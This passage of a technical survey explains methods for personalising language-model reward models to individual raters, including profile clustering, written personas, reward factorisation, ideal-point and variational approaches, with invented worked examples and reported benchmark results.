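A developer may not want a separate profile for everyone, either to protect privacy or because one person's ratings are too few to trust. Sorensen and colleagues therefore group raters around a small number of shared profiles. They sample 100 candidate profiles and use the decoder to predict the rating of every item under each one. For each rater and candidate profile, they then add up the log losses on that rater's earlier ratings. A low total means the profile predicts those ratings well, even if the encoder wrote it about someone else.

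Suppose there are three raters and three candidates, with these invented totals:

| Rater | "Looks to faith for comfort" | "Doesn't presume a stranger's beliefs" | "Prefers practical advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoer | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Atheist | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Chaplain | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With two clusters, each rater joins whichever of the two profiles gives the lower loss. The first and second profiles give a total loss of 2.0 + 2.5 + 2.0 = 6.5, compared with 9.0 for the first and third and 8.0 for the second and third. The algorithm would therefore choose the first and second profiles and put the chaplain in the same cluster as the atheist, although any grouping by religion would separate them.

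With more clusters, there are too many combinations of the 100 profiles to try them all. The algorithm instead starts with an initial set and replaces one profile at a time with the candidate that lowers the total loss most, until no replacement lowers it further. A new rater joins the cluster whose profile best explains their first few ratings. Raters don't need to have judged the same items, because the decoder can predict ratings of any item.

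On DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in the examples, four kept 88% and eight kept 93%. On OpinionQA, two clusters kept over half (51% in the main text, 56% in the detailed results) and eight kept 77%. Eight shared profiles did at least as well on these datasets as individual profiles. One likely reason is that the algorithm checks each candidate profile against the rater's ratings, whereas the encoder writes an individual profile once, without checking it.

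Clustering worked less well on the toxicity ratings, where two clusters gave no improvement and eight kept 46%. On ValuePrism, eight clusters kept only 23%, which is unsurprising given that the "raters" are thousands of different values.

One OpinionQA cluster consists mostly of liberals and the other almost entirely of conservatives, although the encoder's input did not include anyone's ideology. The DICES clusters each mix people of different genders, ages, ethnicities, education levels and countries. On all three datasets where the researchers could compare them, profile clusters predicted judgements better than the best demographic division, with no more groups than that division had.

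### Severity or values?

The two DICES clusters mostly separate tolerant raters from sensitive ones. One profile begins with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior", the other with "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". It is tempting to read these as two sets of values, but they may only describe how readily people click "unsafe". A very simple model could produce the same split:

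P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h(x) − t_r))),

where h(x) is how bad conversation x seems to people in general and t_r is the tolerance of rater r. In this model, everyone agrees on which conversations are worse and differs only on where to draw the line. If raters held distinct values, their rankings would cross. One might object more to a joke about religion than to a sexual remark, and another the reverse.

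Several details support the simple reading. Both DICES profiles describe a rater who puts intention above impact, so that value can't be what separates the clusters. Profiles about particular topics, such as self-harm or sexual exploitation, appear only in the set of eight, and going from four clusters to eight raised the usable information by just 0.005. Sorensen and colleagues also describe overall sensitivity to toxicity as an important dimension. They did not test whether the profiles outperform a model with one tolerance score per rater, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

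A rater's severity can still reflect their values. Someone who rarely marks a conversation as unsafe may believe strongly in free speech, or may be careless. Two clusters failed on the toxicity ratings, which suggests that splitting raters into a tolerant group and a strict group isn't always enough, though the algorithm may also have missed the best pair of clusters.

### Do the profiles make sense, and are the probabilities right?

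A decoder could in principle link certain phrases in a profile to certain ratings for no reason that a reader would recognise. To check for this, Sorensen and colleagues predicted the ratings of each item under 100 profiles and picked the two profiles whose predicted distributions differed most. They then showed Gemini both profiles and both distributions and asked it to match each profile to its distribution. Gemini did so correctly for 92% to 96% of items on the four large datasets, 90% on Habermas and 80% on PRISM, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

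This is good evidence that the decoder responds to the meaning of a profile. But the test used the pairs that differed most, which are the easiest to match, and the judge came from the same model family as the encoder. The test also doesn't show whether a profile is true of the person it describes, because an invented profile would pass just as easily if the decoder responded to it sensibly.

The decoders were also well calibrated, and the researchers trained them for only one pass through the data to keep them so. Training on the dataset was important for calibration, and the trained decoder beat two versions of Gemma that hadn't had this training. Of those two, the instruction-tuned version was more accurate than the base version on five of the six datasets, but the base version had lower loss on four because it was better calibrated.

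Calibrated probabilities make it possible to simulate a group of raters and predict which items will divide them. If p_i(y) is the probability that rater i gives rating y, the chance that two raters agree is

P(agree) = Σ p_1(y) · p_2(y).

In the earlier example, the probability of choosing the religious reply was 0.9 for the churchgoer, 0.2 for the atheist and 0.3 for the chaplain. The chance that the churchgoer and the atheist agree is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. The chance is 34% for the churchgoer and the chaplain, and 62% for the atheist and the chaplain. The predicted agreement for that item is the average of these three figures, 41%.

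Sorensen and colleagues did this with 100 profiles for each item in three datasets, using only profiles that the encoder had written without seeing the item. Predicted agreement correlated with real agreement in all three datasets, and clearly in the toxicity ratings and ValuePrism, but it explained less than 20% of the variation. This is partly because only about five people rated each item, which is too few to measure agreement accurately.

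### SynthesizeMe: checking guesses against held-back choices

The encoder in these experiments gets no feedback on whether its guesses were right. SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues developed for preference pairs, adds such a check. It is meant for people who have made only 5 to 15 choices. With so few, the main difficulty is working out why a person preferred one reply to the other.

The method first sorts a user's choices by time. It uses the earliest 50% to form ideas about the user, the next 20% to check those ideas, and the last 30% for the final test. It then works in three steps.

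1. **Explain the choices.** A language model sees a prompt and two replies, guesses which one the user preferred and gives a reason. If the guess is wrong, the method throws the reason away. It does this for ten random selections of the user's choices and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts the held-back 20%.
2. **Write a persona.** A language model turns the surviving reasons and choices into a short description of the user, which Ryan and colleagues call a persona.
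3. **Choose examples.** The method repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt and keeps the set of past choices that best predicts the held-back 20%.

A language model then predicts the user's later choices from a prompt containing the persona and the examples. Ryan and colleagues also used PRISM's training users to optimise the instructions for writing personas, and found that the same instructions worked for Chatbot Arena.

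The check is much better than none, but it is weak for people with short histories. There are only two replies to choose from, so a wrong reason can still lead to the right guess. The median Chatbot Arena user in the data has seven preference pairs, which leaves one or two for checking. Suppose all ten sets of reasons predicted at random, independently of one another. With two held-back choices, each set would have a one in four chance of predicting both correctly, and the chance that at least one set did so would be 94%. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs, which leaves about four for checking, and the chance that at least one set predicted all four correctly would still be 48%.

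Ryan and colleagues compared the personas with what PRISM's participants had written about the AI they wanted. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona and statement matched strongly. With the largest Llama model, 56.1% of personas matched their own user's statement, but 46% to 47% matched a random user's. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would suit other people nearly as well. That may be why, with the same model, examples alone improved predictions on both datasets and personas alone did not.

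### Several descriptions can fit the same ratings

Some of these failures come from generic profiles, which better models may write less often. A deeper problem is that very different values can lead to the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the encoder may pick one explanation arbitrarily.

Imagine that someone has chosen the secular reply three times when a grieving user had not mentioned religion. This could be the atheist, who finds talk of faith hollow, or the chaplain, who doesn't want to presume. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two descriptions:

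(odds after the ratings) = (odds before) × P(ratings | chaplain) / P(ratings | atheist).

If the three choices are as likely under one description as under the other, the last fraction is 1 and the ratings don't change the odds. Ten more choices of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

The difference appears when a user writes, "I'm a Catholic and I've lost my father." Suppose the chaplain would now choose the religious reply with a probability of 0.8 and the atheist with a probability of 0.1. A model that gives both descriptions equal weight should predict the religious reply with a probability of 0.45. If the rater is the chaplain and picks that reply, the log loss is 0.80. A model that picks one description at random has a loss of 0.22 if that description is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, or 1.26 on average. Listing several possible motives in a profile, as the encoder's instructions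 encourage, is therefore safer than giving only one.

One judgement on the replies to the Catholic user would also remove much of the doubt. If the rater picks the religious reply, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of the chaplain's description. Sorensen and colleagues suggest choosing items for a person to rate so that each answer helps distinguish between the explanations that still fit their ratings.

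Different models may also interpret the same evidence differently. When Koo and colleagues had models rate the values in people's messages, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 consistently disagreed where the evidence was weak, for example when a decision to put off work might suggest that someone cares little about tradition or conformity. The researchers concluded that the models applied different standards of evidence and that neither was more correct. They also had the model rate how strong the evidence was for each value, so that doubtful ratings would count for less.

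*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) uses another test, which can at least expose generic profiles. Given a profile, a language model ranks several texts by how likely the person was to have written them. Given a text, it ranks several profiles by how well they describe its author. A profile that suits everybody should do badly at both tasks. But a profile can pass without capturing anything about values. For example, a profile of someone who reviews kitchen appliances will match a review of a toaster because both are about appliances. Similarly, the atheist's profile and the chaplain's would both match the same three secular choices.

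### Letting people correct their profiles

A good way to deal with competing explanations is to ask the person. Someone who sees "finds religious language hollow" in her profile can replace it with "doesn't want to presume a stranger's beliefs". She could not make this correction to a vector of numbers that a model had learned about her. Sorensen and colleagues compare the process to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements until the two fit together. Here the ratings are the judgements, and the profile contains proposed principles that the person can accept or reject.

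Correcting a person's written profile can't achieve much unless the predictions depend on its text. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reports a case where they hardly did. For each of 200 people, a recommender that relies on written user profiles ranked one item the person had chosen against 99 they had not. It scored 0.542 when it saw the items' titles and 0.510 when it saw their descriptions, barely above the 0.5 of random ranking. Recommending the most popular items scored 0.697.

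The researchers blame the training rather than the use of written profiles. The system had learned to predict ratings only for items that people had already chosen, and it could do this well by adding a score for the user's generosity to a score for the item's quality, which is the severity problem again. A low prediction error therefore doesn't show that a model uses the content of a profile, so a developer should test whether changing the profile changes the predictions in the right direction. Sorensen and colleagues' matching test suggests that their decoder would respond to large corrections to a profile, but it is less clear that it would respond to small ones.

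People may also be poor judges of their own profiles, as the weak link in PRISM between stated priorities and later reasons suggests. A user might delete an accurate line because it is unflattering, or add a value she wants to hold but seldom acts on. The edited profile might predict her ratings less well, but she may still prefer a chatbot that follows it. Some people may not want a system to infer their values from their ratings. For them, Sorensen and colleagues suggest starting with an interview, in which people choose what to reveal. The researchers leave it to future work to ask people how well the profiles represent them.

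## Reward models with a separate part for each person

A written profile contains only what a language model could put into words. A developer can instead learn a few numbers for each person directly from their choices. Training a complete reward model for each person would also learn from choices, but it takes far more answers than most people will give. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with simulated users, learning a few numbers per person matched individual reward models using about 25 times fewer answers.

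These reward models have two parts. A large shared part, trained on everybody's preference pairs, learns how replies differ. A small personal part, sometimes fewer than ten numbers, represents how those differences affect one person's choices. Existing designs differ mainly in what the personal numbers stand for and how the system finds them for a new person.

### Shared basis rewards and personal weights

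Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a method called reward factorisation. The shared part gives each reply several scores, called basis rewards, and a person's own reward is a weighted sum of them:

s(x, r) = w₁(r) · φ₁(x) + … + w_B(r) · φ_B(x),

where φ₁ to φ_B are the basis rewards and w₁(r) to w_B(r) are the weights of person r. In LoRe, no weight can be negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

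Nobody decides in advance what the basis rewards measure. Training starts from preference pairs labelled with a code for the person who chose, and finds the basis rewards and everyone's weights together by minimising

Σ_r (1/n_r) Σ ln(1 + e^(−(s(chosen, r) − s(rejected, r)))),

where the inner sum covers the n_r pairs that person r judged. This is the log loss of the Bradley-Terry model, averaged within each person so that people with long histories don't dominate. In the experiments, an existing reward model first turns each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. Training then only has to learn how to combine those numbers into basis rewards.

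For a new user, the system keeps the basis rewards fixed and looks for the weights that best explain the user's first few choices.

Suppose one basis reward measures religious comfort and the other measures how well a reply avoids making assumptions about anyone's beliefs. For the grieving user, the religious reply scores 1.0 higher than the secular one on the first and 0.8 lower on the second.

| Rater | Weights | Difference in reward | Probability of choosing the religious reply |
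|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoer | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.64 | 65% |
| Chaplain | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.44 | 39% |

The model predicts both people correctly without knowing anyone's religion. Its probabilities are moderate, however, and changing the weights can't make them much more extreme, since even (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 73% and 31%. Because each person's weights must add up to 1, LoRe can make a much more confident prediction for the churchgoer only by enlarging the basis rewards, which affects the predictions for everybody.

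### Opposite tastes need a negative weight or a second basis

With a single basis reward, LoRe's rules give everyone a weight of 1, so the result is a shared reward model. Without the rule that weights add up to 1, people could have different weights, but the weights still couldn't be negative. If the religious reply scores 1.0 higher, the model would therefore give everyone at least a 50% chance of choosing it. A weight of zero could represent someone indifferent to religion, but no allowed weight could represent the atheist, who dislikes what the churchgoer likes.

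The same problem can occur with several basis rewards. If all of them score one reply above the other, every possible weighted average does too, so LoRe predicts that everyone is more likely to prefer that reply.

One solution is to learn another basis reward that runs in the opposite direction. The alternative is to allow negative weights, as Shenfeld and colleagues do in their system, PReF. A single basis reward is then enough for two people with opposite preferences. For example, weights of 1 and −1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%.

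In PReF, the best weights and the best basis rewards depend on each other, so training from random starting values can produce quite different results. Shenfeld and colleagues instead begin with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies. They use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the table. Training starts from these patterns and refines them, with a penalty on large weights. Finding a new user's weights is much easier, because the basis rewards are already fixed and the problem is an ordinary logistic regression with one best solution.

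The table is useful only if several people have judged the same pairs. PRISM has one rater per prompt, so PReF used language models to simulate PRISM's participants and generate 50 judgements per prompt. Its results on PRISM are therefore about simulated people.

### PAL: people as points in a space

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, take a different approach, based on the psychologist Clyde Coombs's ideal point model. Each reply is a point in a space, each person has an ideal point in the same space, and people tend to choose the reply closer to their ideal. In the first version of PAL, the probability that person r prefers A to B is

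h(‖f(B) − f(a_r)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a_r)‖²),

where a_r is the person's ideal point, ‖ ‖² is squared distance, and h is a function that turns a positive difference into a probability above 50%. Texts that are close together as embeddings may not seem similar to people, so PAL learns a function, f, that moves the points into a space where distance matches people's choices better.

Ideal points can represent a preference for moderation. Imagine three condolence messages scored by how religious they are: 0 for a secular message, 0.4 for one that mentions faith briefly and 1 for a prayer. A person whose ideal is 0.5 is at squared distances of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.25 from them, so she prefers the brief mention. A model that used a positive or negative weight on the amount of religion instead would always rank the brief mention second.

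PAL doesn't learn each ideal point from nothing. It learns a few prototypes, p₁ to p_K, and places each person at a weighted average of them:

a_r = w₁(r) · p₁ + … + w_K(r) · p_K.

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in LoRe. If the prototypes in the example are at 0 and 1, a person with equal weights is at 0.5. Someone with all their weight on one prototype would rank the three messages in the opposite order from someone with all their weight on the other.

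During training, PAL repeatedly takes a batch of comparisons, computes the ideal points of the people who made them, measures the distance from each person's ideal point to the two replies they compared, and adjusts f, the prototypes and the weights to reduce the error. For a new user, it adjusts only the weights. Before the user has made any choices, it can use the average ideal point of the people in the training data.

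In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt. This matters for the chaplain, whose choice depends on whether the user has mentioned a faith. His weights stay the same, but each prototype becomes a function that produces a different ideal for each prompt. This version measures closeness by the angle between two vectors instead of the distance between two points. Bose and colleagues point out that this makes it a special case of reward factorisation.

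PAL works very well when researchers create the differences between users. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pictures and gave two groups of users different favourite colours. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a shared model. With real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, PAL's accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, effectively a shared model, and 59.7% with five.

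The summary data may contain few differences between raters, because they followed strict guidelines and the project kept only those who agreed sufficiently with its own researchers. A large dataset of picture preferences, also used for PAL, has a similar problem. People who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time in its training data and always agreed in its test data, so personalisation could not improve predictions for those test pairs.

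### Variational preference learning: reading a person's choices

LoRe, PReF and PAL all have to fit weights to each new user's answers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead train a second network, an encoder, that reads a person's choices and produces the personal numbers directly. The method, VPL for short, works as follows:

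1. A language model turns each prompt and reply into an embedding.
2. The encoder processes each of the person's pairs, including which reply they chose, and combines the results.
3. It outputs a mean and a variance for every number in a hidden vector, z. Together these describe a normal distribution, which is wide if the choices leave room for doubt.
4. The reward network receives a vector drawn from this distribution along with the embedding of a new reply, and outputs a reward.

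Training maximises

E[ln P(y | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution for the person and p is a fixed distribution that represents what is known before seeing any choices. The first term rewards the model for predicting which reply the person chose. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p. It discourages the encoder from drawing strong conclusions unless they improve the predictions.

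The system adapts to a new user by running the encoder once on their choices. The researchers trained the network on four or eight copies of each new pair, each with a different selection of the same person's other choices. Without these copies, the encoder did not learn well on larger datasets.

VPL also rescales its learned rewards, because they varied greatly in size from one user to another. This causes trouble when a developer trains one system on many people's rewards. VPL replaces each raw reward with the average probability that the item would beat the others in that user's data, which is always between 0 and 1.

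The language experiments used simulated users. In one, each user always chose either the more helpful answer or the more honest one, according to existing scores, and the model had to infer which type the user was. Using GPT-2, a small language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a shared model. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which both types of user agreed, so a shared model could hardly do better than chance. The same was true of distributional preference learning, which estimates how much rewards vary across people but not which person holds which view. With four types of user instead of two, VPL's accuracy fell to 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the shared model.

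### Adding uncertainty to the weights

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines VPL's encoder with LoRe's weighted sum. The system, VRF, turns each of a user's choices into a normal distribution in a space of preferences, then multiplies these distributions together, so choices with a lower variance count for more. If one choice gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 1 and another gives a mean of 3 with a variance of 4, the combined mean is 1.4, rather than the simple average of 2, and the combined variance is 0.8.

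Each basis reward also has a distribution in this space. The closer a user's distribution is to a basis reward's, the more weight that basis reward gets. The system computes each distance from the means and spreads of the two distributions, then converts the distances into positive weights that add up to 1.

VRF then makes a less confident prediction when the basis rewards disagree about a pair. If d is the weighted average difference in reward and v is the weighted variance of the differences around it, the probability is

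1 / (1 + e^(−m)), with m = d / √(1 + πv/8).

For the churchgoer in the earlier example, d is 0.64 and v is 0.52, so the adjustment lowers her probability of choosing the religious reply only from 65% to 64%. It matters more for larger rewards. If the basis differences were 10 and −8, the ordinary formula would give 99.8% and VRF's 80%.

These variances may not measure uncertainty about the person. The combined variance would still be 0.8 if the second choice had pointed to 30 instead of 3, because the formula doesn't compare the choices, yet Lee and colleagues want inconsistent users to get wider distributions. v is also large for anyone whose weights are spread over conflicting basis rewards, including a chaplain whose mixed values the system has estimated precisely.

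Calibration did improve on PRISM. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points for a shared model to 2.7 for VRF. However, the comparison does not include a shared model with its probabilities moved closer to 50%, and that adjustment might have produced some of the same improvement.

The encoder is also fast. Once the language model has processed a user's choices, VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds to find the weights, compared with 83 to 114 for PAL, LoRe and PReF. For a million users, this step takes about ten minutes instead of a day or more.

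### Reward models that reason about the user in text

Like SynthesizeMe, *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes each user in words, but it keeps the idea of prototypes. It receives three of a user's earlier choices and a new prompt with two replies. It then writes a description of the user, derives a scoring scheme for that prompt, and scores each reply. SynthesizeMe infers a description once and uses it for every prompt, whereas P-GenRM's scoring scheme can favour specific suggestions about music but several points of view on a moral question for the same person.

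Training has three stages. First, the model imitates examples of such reasoning written by OpenAI's o3 model. Next, reinforcement learning rewards it for scoring the chosen reply higher and for covering the user's stated preferences, as judged by another language model. Finally, it trains on a growing share of difficult pairs.

At test time, P-GenRM can write several scoring schemes for the same user and average the scores. It can also add scores based on the choices of similar users, whom it finds by grouping people around 50 prototypes. The best combination, 16 schemes for the user and 8 from similar users, raised accuracy on PRISM from 65.3% to 68.1%. Using 32 schemes for the user alone reached 67.7%, so including similar users mainly saved computation.

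Using only similar people's choices reduced accuracy on PRISM to 57.7%, well below a shared model's. This is good evidence that the user's own choices affect the predictions. It doesn't show how much they help, because a misleading history may be worse than none. Some of P-GenRM's advantage may also come from reasoning before it scores, which the shared model in the comparison doesn't do.

The next table compares the gains with different kinds of users. Each row has its own data and underlying model, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

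| System and test | Users | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, pictures with colour filters | Constructed preferences | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| VPL, helpful or honest answers | Constructed | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| VRF, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| PAL, Reddit summaries | Real | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| VRF, Reddit summaries | Real | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| VRF, PRISM | Real | 60.1% | 61.8% |
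| P-GenRM, PRISM | Real | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, Chatbot Arena | Real | 67.2% | 72.7% |

The gains are much smaller with real people, who may not fit the models' assumptions as closely as simulated users, who often fit them by design. Each PersonalLLM user, for instance, is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure that reward factorisation assumes. The largest gain with real people, on Chatbot Arena, comes from a test with only 131 users.

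The ranking of the older methods also varies between comparisons. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, VPL scored 80% and PAL 59% after ten answers from simulated users. When Lee and colleagues tested both methods on new PRISM users, PAL was slightly ahead, with 60.8% to VPL's 58.8%. LoRe scored 59.7% in the same test. Its developers had reported 71% with a larger model, but a later correction applies to their published accuracies.

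Shenfeld and colleagues also asked real people to judge newly written replies. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 choices, which PReF used to learn their weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's default reply and a personalised version. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, plus or minus about 10 points. The basis rewards came entirely from simulated users, so this result with real people is encouraging. But the volunteers never compared their own version with one written for somebody else, and some of the changes may have appealed to almost everyone.

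### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Many randomly chosen questions reveal little about a new user. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to a new user being the atheist or the chaplain. One bit of information would be enough to tell which one the user is. With the probabilities used earlier, asking about the original grieving user provides only 0.01 bits, while asking about the Catholic user provides 0.40.

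VPL uses this principle to pick a set of questions, choosing the pairs whose answers should reveal the most about the hidden vector. This halved the number of questions needed, but only in simulated control tasks where an agent had to learn a user's preferences. Poddar and colleagues suggest it could also work for language models.

PReF chooses one pair at a time. After each answer it updates its estimate of the user's weights and a matrix, H, that records how much the answers have revealed about each combination of basis rewards. If φ is the list of differences between two replies, the system looks for the pair with the largest value of

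φᵀ H⁻¹ φ,

which measures how uncertain the prediction for that pair still is. Suppose a user has answered four questions in which the replies differed only in formality, and H now has a value of 2 for formality and 1 for religious content, with no link between them. Another pair that differs by one unit in formality scores 1/2, while a pair that differs by one unit in religious content scores 1. PReF would ask about religion next.

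The method can also generate its own pair of replies, one that scores high on the uncertain combination and one that scores low, instead of finding a suitable pair in a dataset. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. But the method can only resolve uncertainty about the basis rewards it already has. If none of them captures respect for a stranger's beliefs, no questions will reveal how much the chaplain cares about it.

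### What the personal numbers can't show

Even well-chosen questions give a model little information about each person. Bose and colleagues' version of PRISM has about four pairs of replies per person for fitting weights. A set of four pairs has only 16 possible combinations of choices, so it can separate people into at most 16 groups. More basis rewards allow finer distinctions but need more answers. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit in using more than six basis rewards. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, adding prototypes reduced accuracy when each person gave too few answers.

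A second problem is that the basis rewards and weights have no unique meaning, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, a developer could replace the two basis rewards with their sum and their difference. The gaps between the replies would then be 0.2 and 1.8 instead of 1.0 and −0.8. If the churchgoer's weights became 0.5 and 0.3, the difference in reward would still be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.64. Weights of 0.5 and −0.3 would still give the chaplain −0.44.

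Both versions make the same predictions for every possible pair, so preference data can't show which is right. In one, the churchgoer puts four times as much weight on religious comfort as the chaplain does, while in the other the two have the same first weight and opposite second weights. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, which rules out the second version, but it could still move the two basis rewards further apart and everyone's weights closer together without changing any predictions. A weight of 0.8 therefore can't be read like a score on a values questionnaire, and a person's weights from one training run can't be compared with those from another.

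Developers sometimes try to work out what each part means after the model has learned it. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the replies that scored highest and lowest on each of PReF's basis rewards and asked it to label each reward. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These resemble the traits the researchers had given their simulated users, so PReF had found the right patterns, but they concern style.

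The training objective does not favour values over style. If length explains more choices than religion does, a basis reward for length reduces the loss more. If the religious replies in the data are always longer, the two preferences can't be separated, because a devout person and someone who likes detail will make the same choices and get the same weights. Including pairs that differ in religious content but not in length would separate them.

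P-GenRM's written reasoning makes this kind of problem easier to notice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a PRISM user who asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions. P-GenRM writes that this user gives values much more importance on ethical topics, with a score of 30. But its scoring scheme then assigns only 5 of 100 points to values and tone, compared with 30 to helpfulness and depth and 20 to fluency and clarity.

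## Testing whether a model has learned the individual

A personalised reward model can predict most of a person's choices without having learned anything about that person. Suppose someone judges 100 pairs of replies. In 80 of them, one reply is better and 90% of people choose it. The other 20 divide people evenly according to their values. A shared model, which makes the same predictions for everyone, can correctly predict 90% of the choices in the first group and half of those in the second, for an accuracy of 82%. A model that also predicted every choice in the second group correctly would score 92%.

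An accuracy of 82% would therefore be no evidence of personalisation. To show personalisation, a model has to predict the person-specific signal, the part of someone's judgements that can be predicted from information about them but not from the average rater. In this example, that signal can add at most 10 percentage points to accuracy.

### Four controls

The most basic control is a shared model trained on the same judgements as the personalised model. The data must be the same because more training data usually improves a model, whether or not it reveals anything about individuals. The cleanest way to make this comparison is to train a personalised model, remove its personal part and measure how far accuracy falls.

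Another control replaces the rater's history with somebody else's. If the model predicts the atheist's judgements as well from the churchgoer's past choices as from the atheist's own, it isn't using anything specific to the atheist. The examples may still help, because they show what the task is and how people tend to answer.

These two controls can give different results. The table shows three possible patterns, with invented accuracies.

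| Own history | Another person's history | Shared model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 65% | Examples help, but it doesn't matter whose they are |
| 70% | 65% | 70% | The wrong history misleads the model, and the right one adds nothing |
| 70% | 65% | 65% | The model has found person-specific signal |

If a method finds no personal signal, either there is none or the method can't detect it. Researchers can test the method by planting a signal. They invent raters with known preferences, or alter real data so that half the people favour some quality and the other half dislike it, and see whether the method recovers those preferences.

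The last control is each rater's own consistency. If raters often change their answers when they see the same item again, no model can predict them perfectly, and modest accuracy may be close to the best possible.

### A shared model that beat the personalised ones

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users left after filtering. Their last filter kept only pairs of replies on which five AI judges disagreed, which should remove most pairs with an obviously better reply. In the example above, it would leave mainly the 20 divisive pairs. But AI judges can also disagree because two replies are about equally good, and a person's choice between those may be close to random. The filter may therefore lower the best possible accuracy as well as the shared model's.

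The researchers tested on about half of the users and kept the others for training and tuning. These are the results for PRISM with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompted judge, nothing about the user | 52.8% |
| Prompted judge with demographics | 54.1% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 55.2% |
| PAL | 54.2% |
| Group preference optimisation | 56.5% |
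| Variational preference learning | 58.2% |
| Shared reward model, fine-tuned | 64.3% |
| The same reward model with personas | 63.1% |

Group preference optimisation trains a network to predict a user's choices from embeddings of their earlier choices. The margins of error are 1.2 to 1.8 points, so the shared model clearly outperforms every personalised method trained without it.

The shared model had more training data, however. It doesn't need user histories, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on unfiltered data, with about 43,500 training entries from PRISM. The filtered PRISM data contain only 16,705 pairs, including those for testing. The shared model also trained on the test users' earlier choices, though without information about who had made them. Some or all of its lead may come from this extra data.

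Adding personas to the fine-tuned model is a fairer test, because both versions learned from the same choices. Personas lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about a point and raised a larger model's by half a point. On Chatbot Arena, personas and examples together raised the smaller model's accuracy from 68.3% to 69.7%, but with only 89 test users, the margins of error are over 5 points. None of these differences is clear. Many PRISM users also had too little data for a persona, so about 40% of the training entries didn't have one.

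### Splitting a reward into shared and personal parts

Reward basis decomposition makes the comparison inside a single model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start from LoRe's weighted sum of basis rewards but split each person's weights in two:

w(r) = w̄ + δ(r),

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ(r) is how far person r departs from it. Training fits both parts and the basis rewards together, with separate penalties that keep the shared and personal rewards small. Unlike in LoRe, weights can be negative. Setting every δ(r) to zero after training leaves a shared model that has learned from exactly the same data.

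In the earlier LoRe example, the churchgoer had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the chaplain had 0.2 and 0.8. If the shared weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the churchgoer's deviation is (0.3, −0.3) and the chaplain's is (−0.3, 0.3). With these deviations, the model predicts a 65% chance that the churchgoer will choose the religious reply and a 39% chance that the chaplain will. Without them, it predicts 52% for both, so it wrongly predicts that the chaplain will choose the religious reply.

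The researchers applied the method to PRISM, with 1,029 users, and to 200 annotators from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English (median 225). An existing reward model, Skywork, turned the replies into embeddings. On Community Alignment, Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of choices. Reward basis decomposition added 3.0 percentage points, while LoRe with five or more basis rewards scored 3.2 points below Skywork. LoRe had memorised its training data. It predicted 99.5% of choices on pairs it had seen and 61% on new ones.

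All of the 3-point gain came from the shared part. Removing everyone's deviations changed accuracy by 0.07 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than another person's weights did.

Eldagla and colleagues tested several explanations for this. The penalty might have shrunk the personal parts too much, but removing it made no difference. Some annotators might have made too few choices, but the 37 people with at least 250 pairs didn't benefit either. Personal weights might be more useful for new users, so they trained on 140 people, then fixed the basis rewards and shared weights and fitted deviations for the other 60.

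| Choices from each new user | Skywork | Shared part only | With personal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

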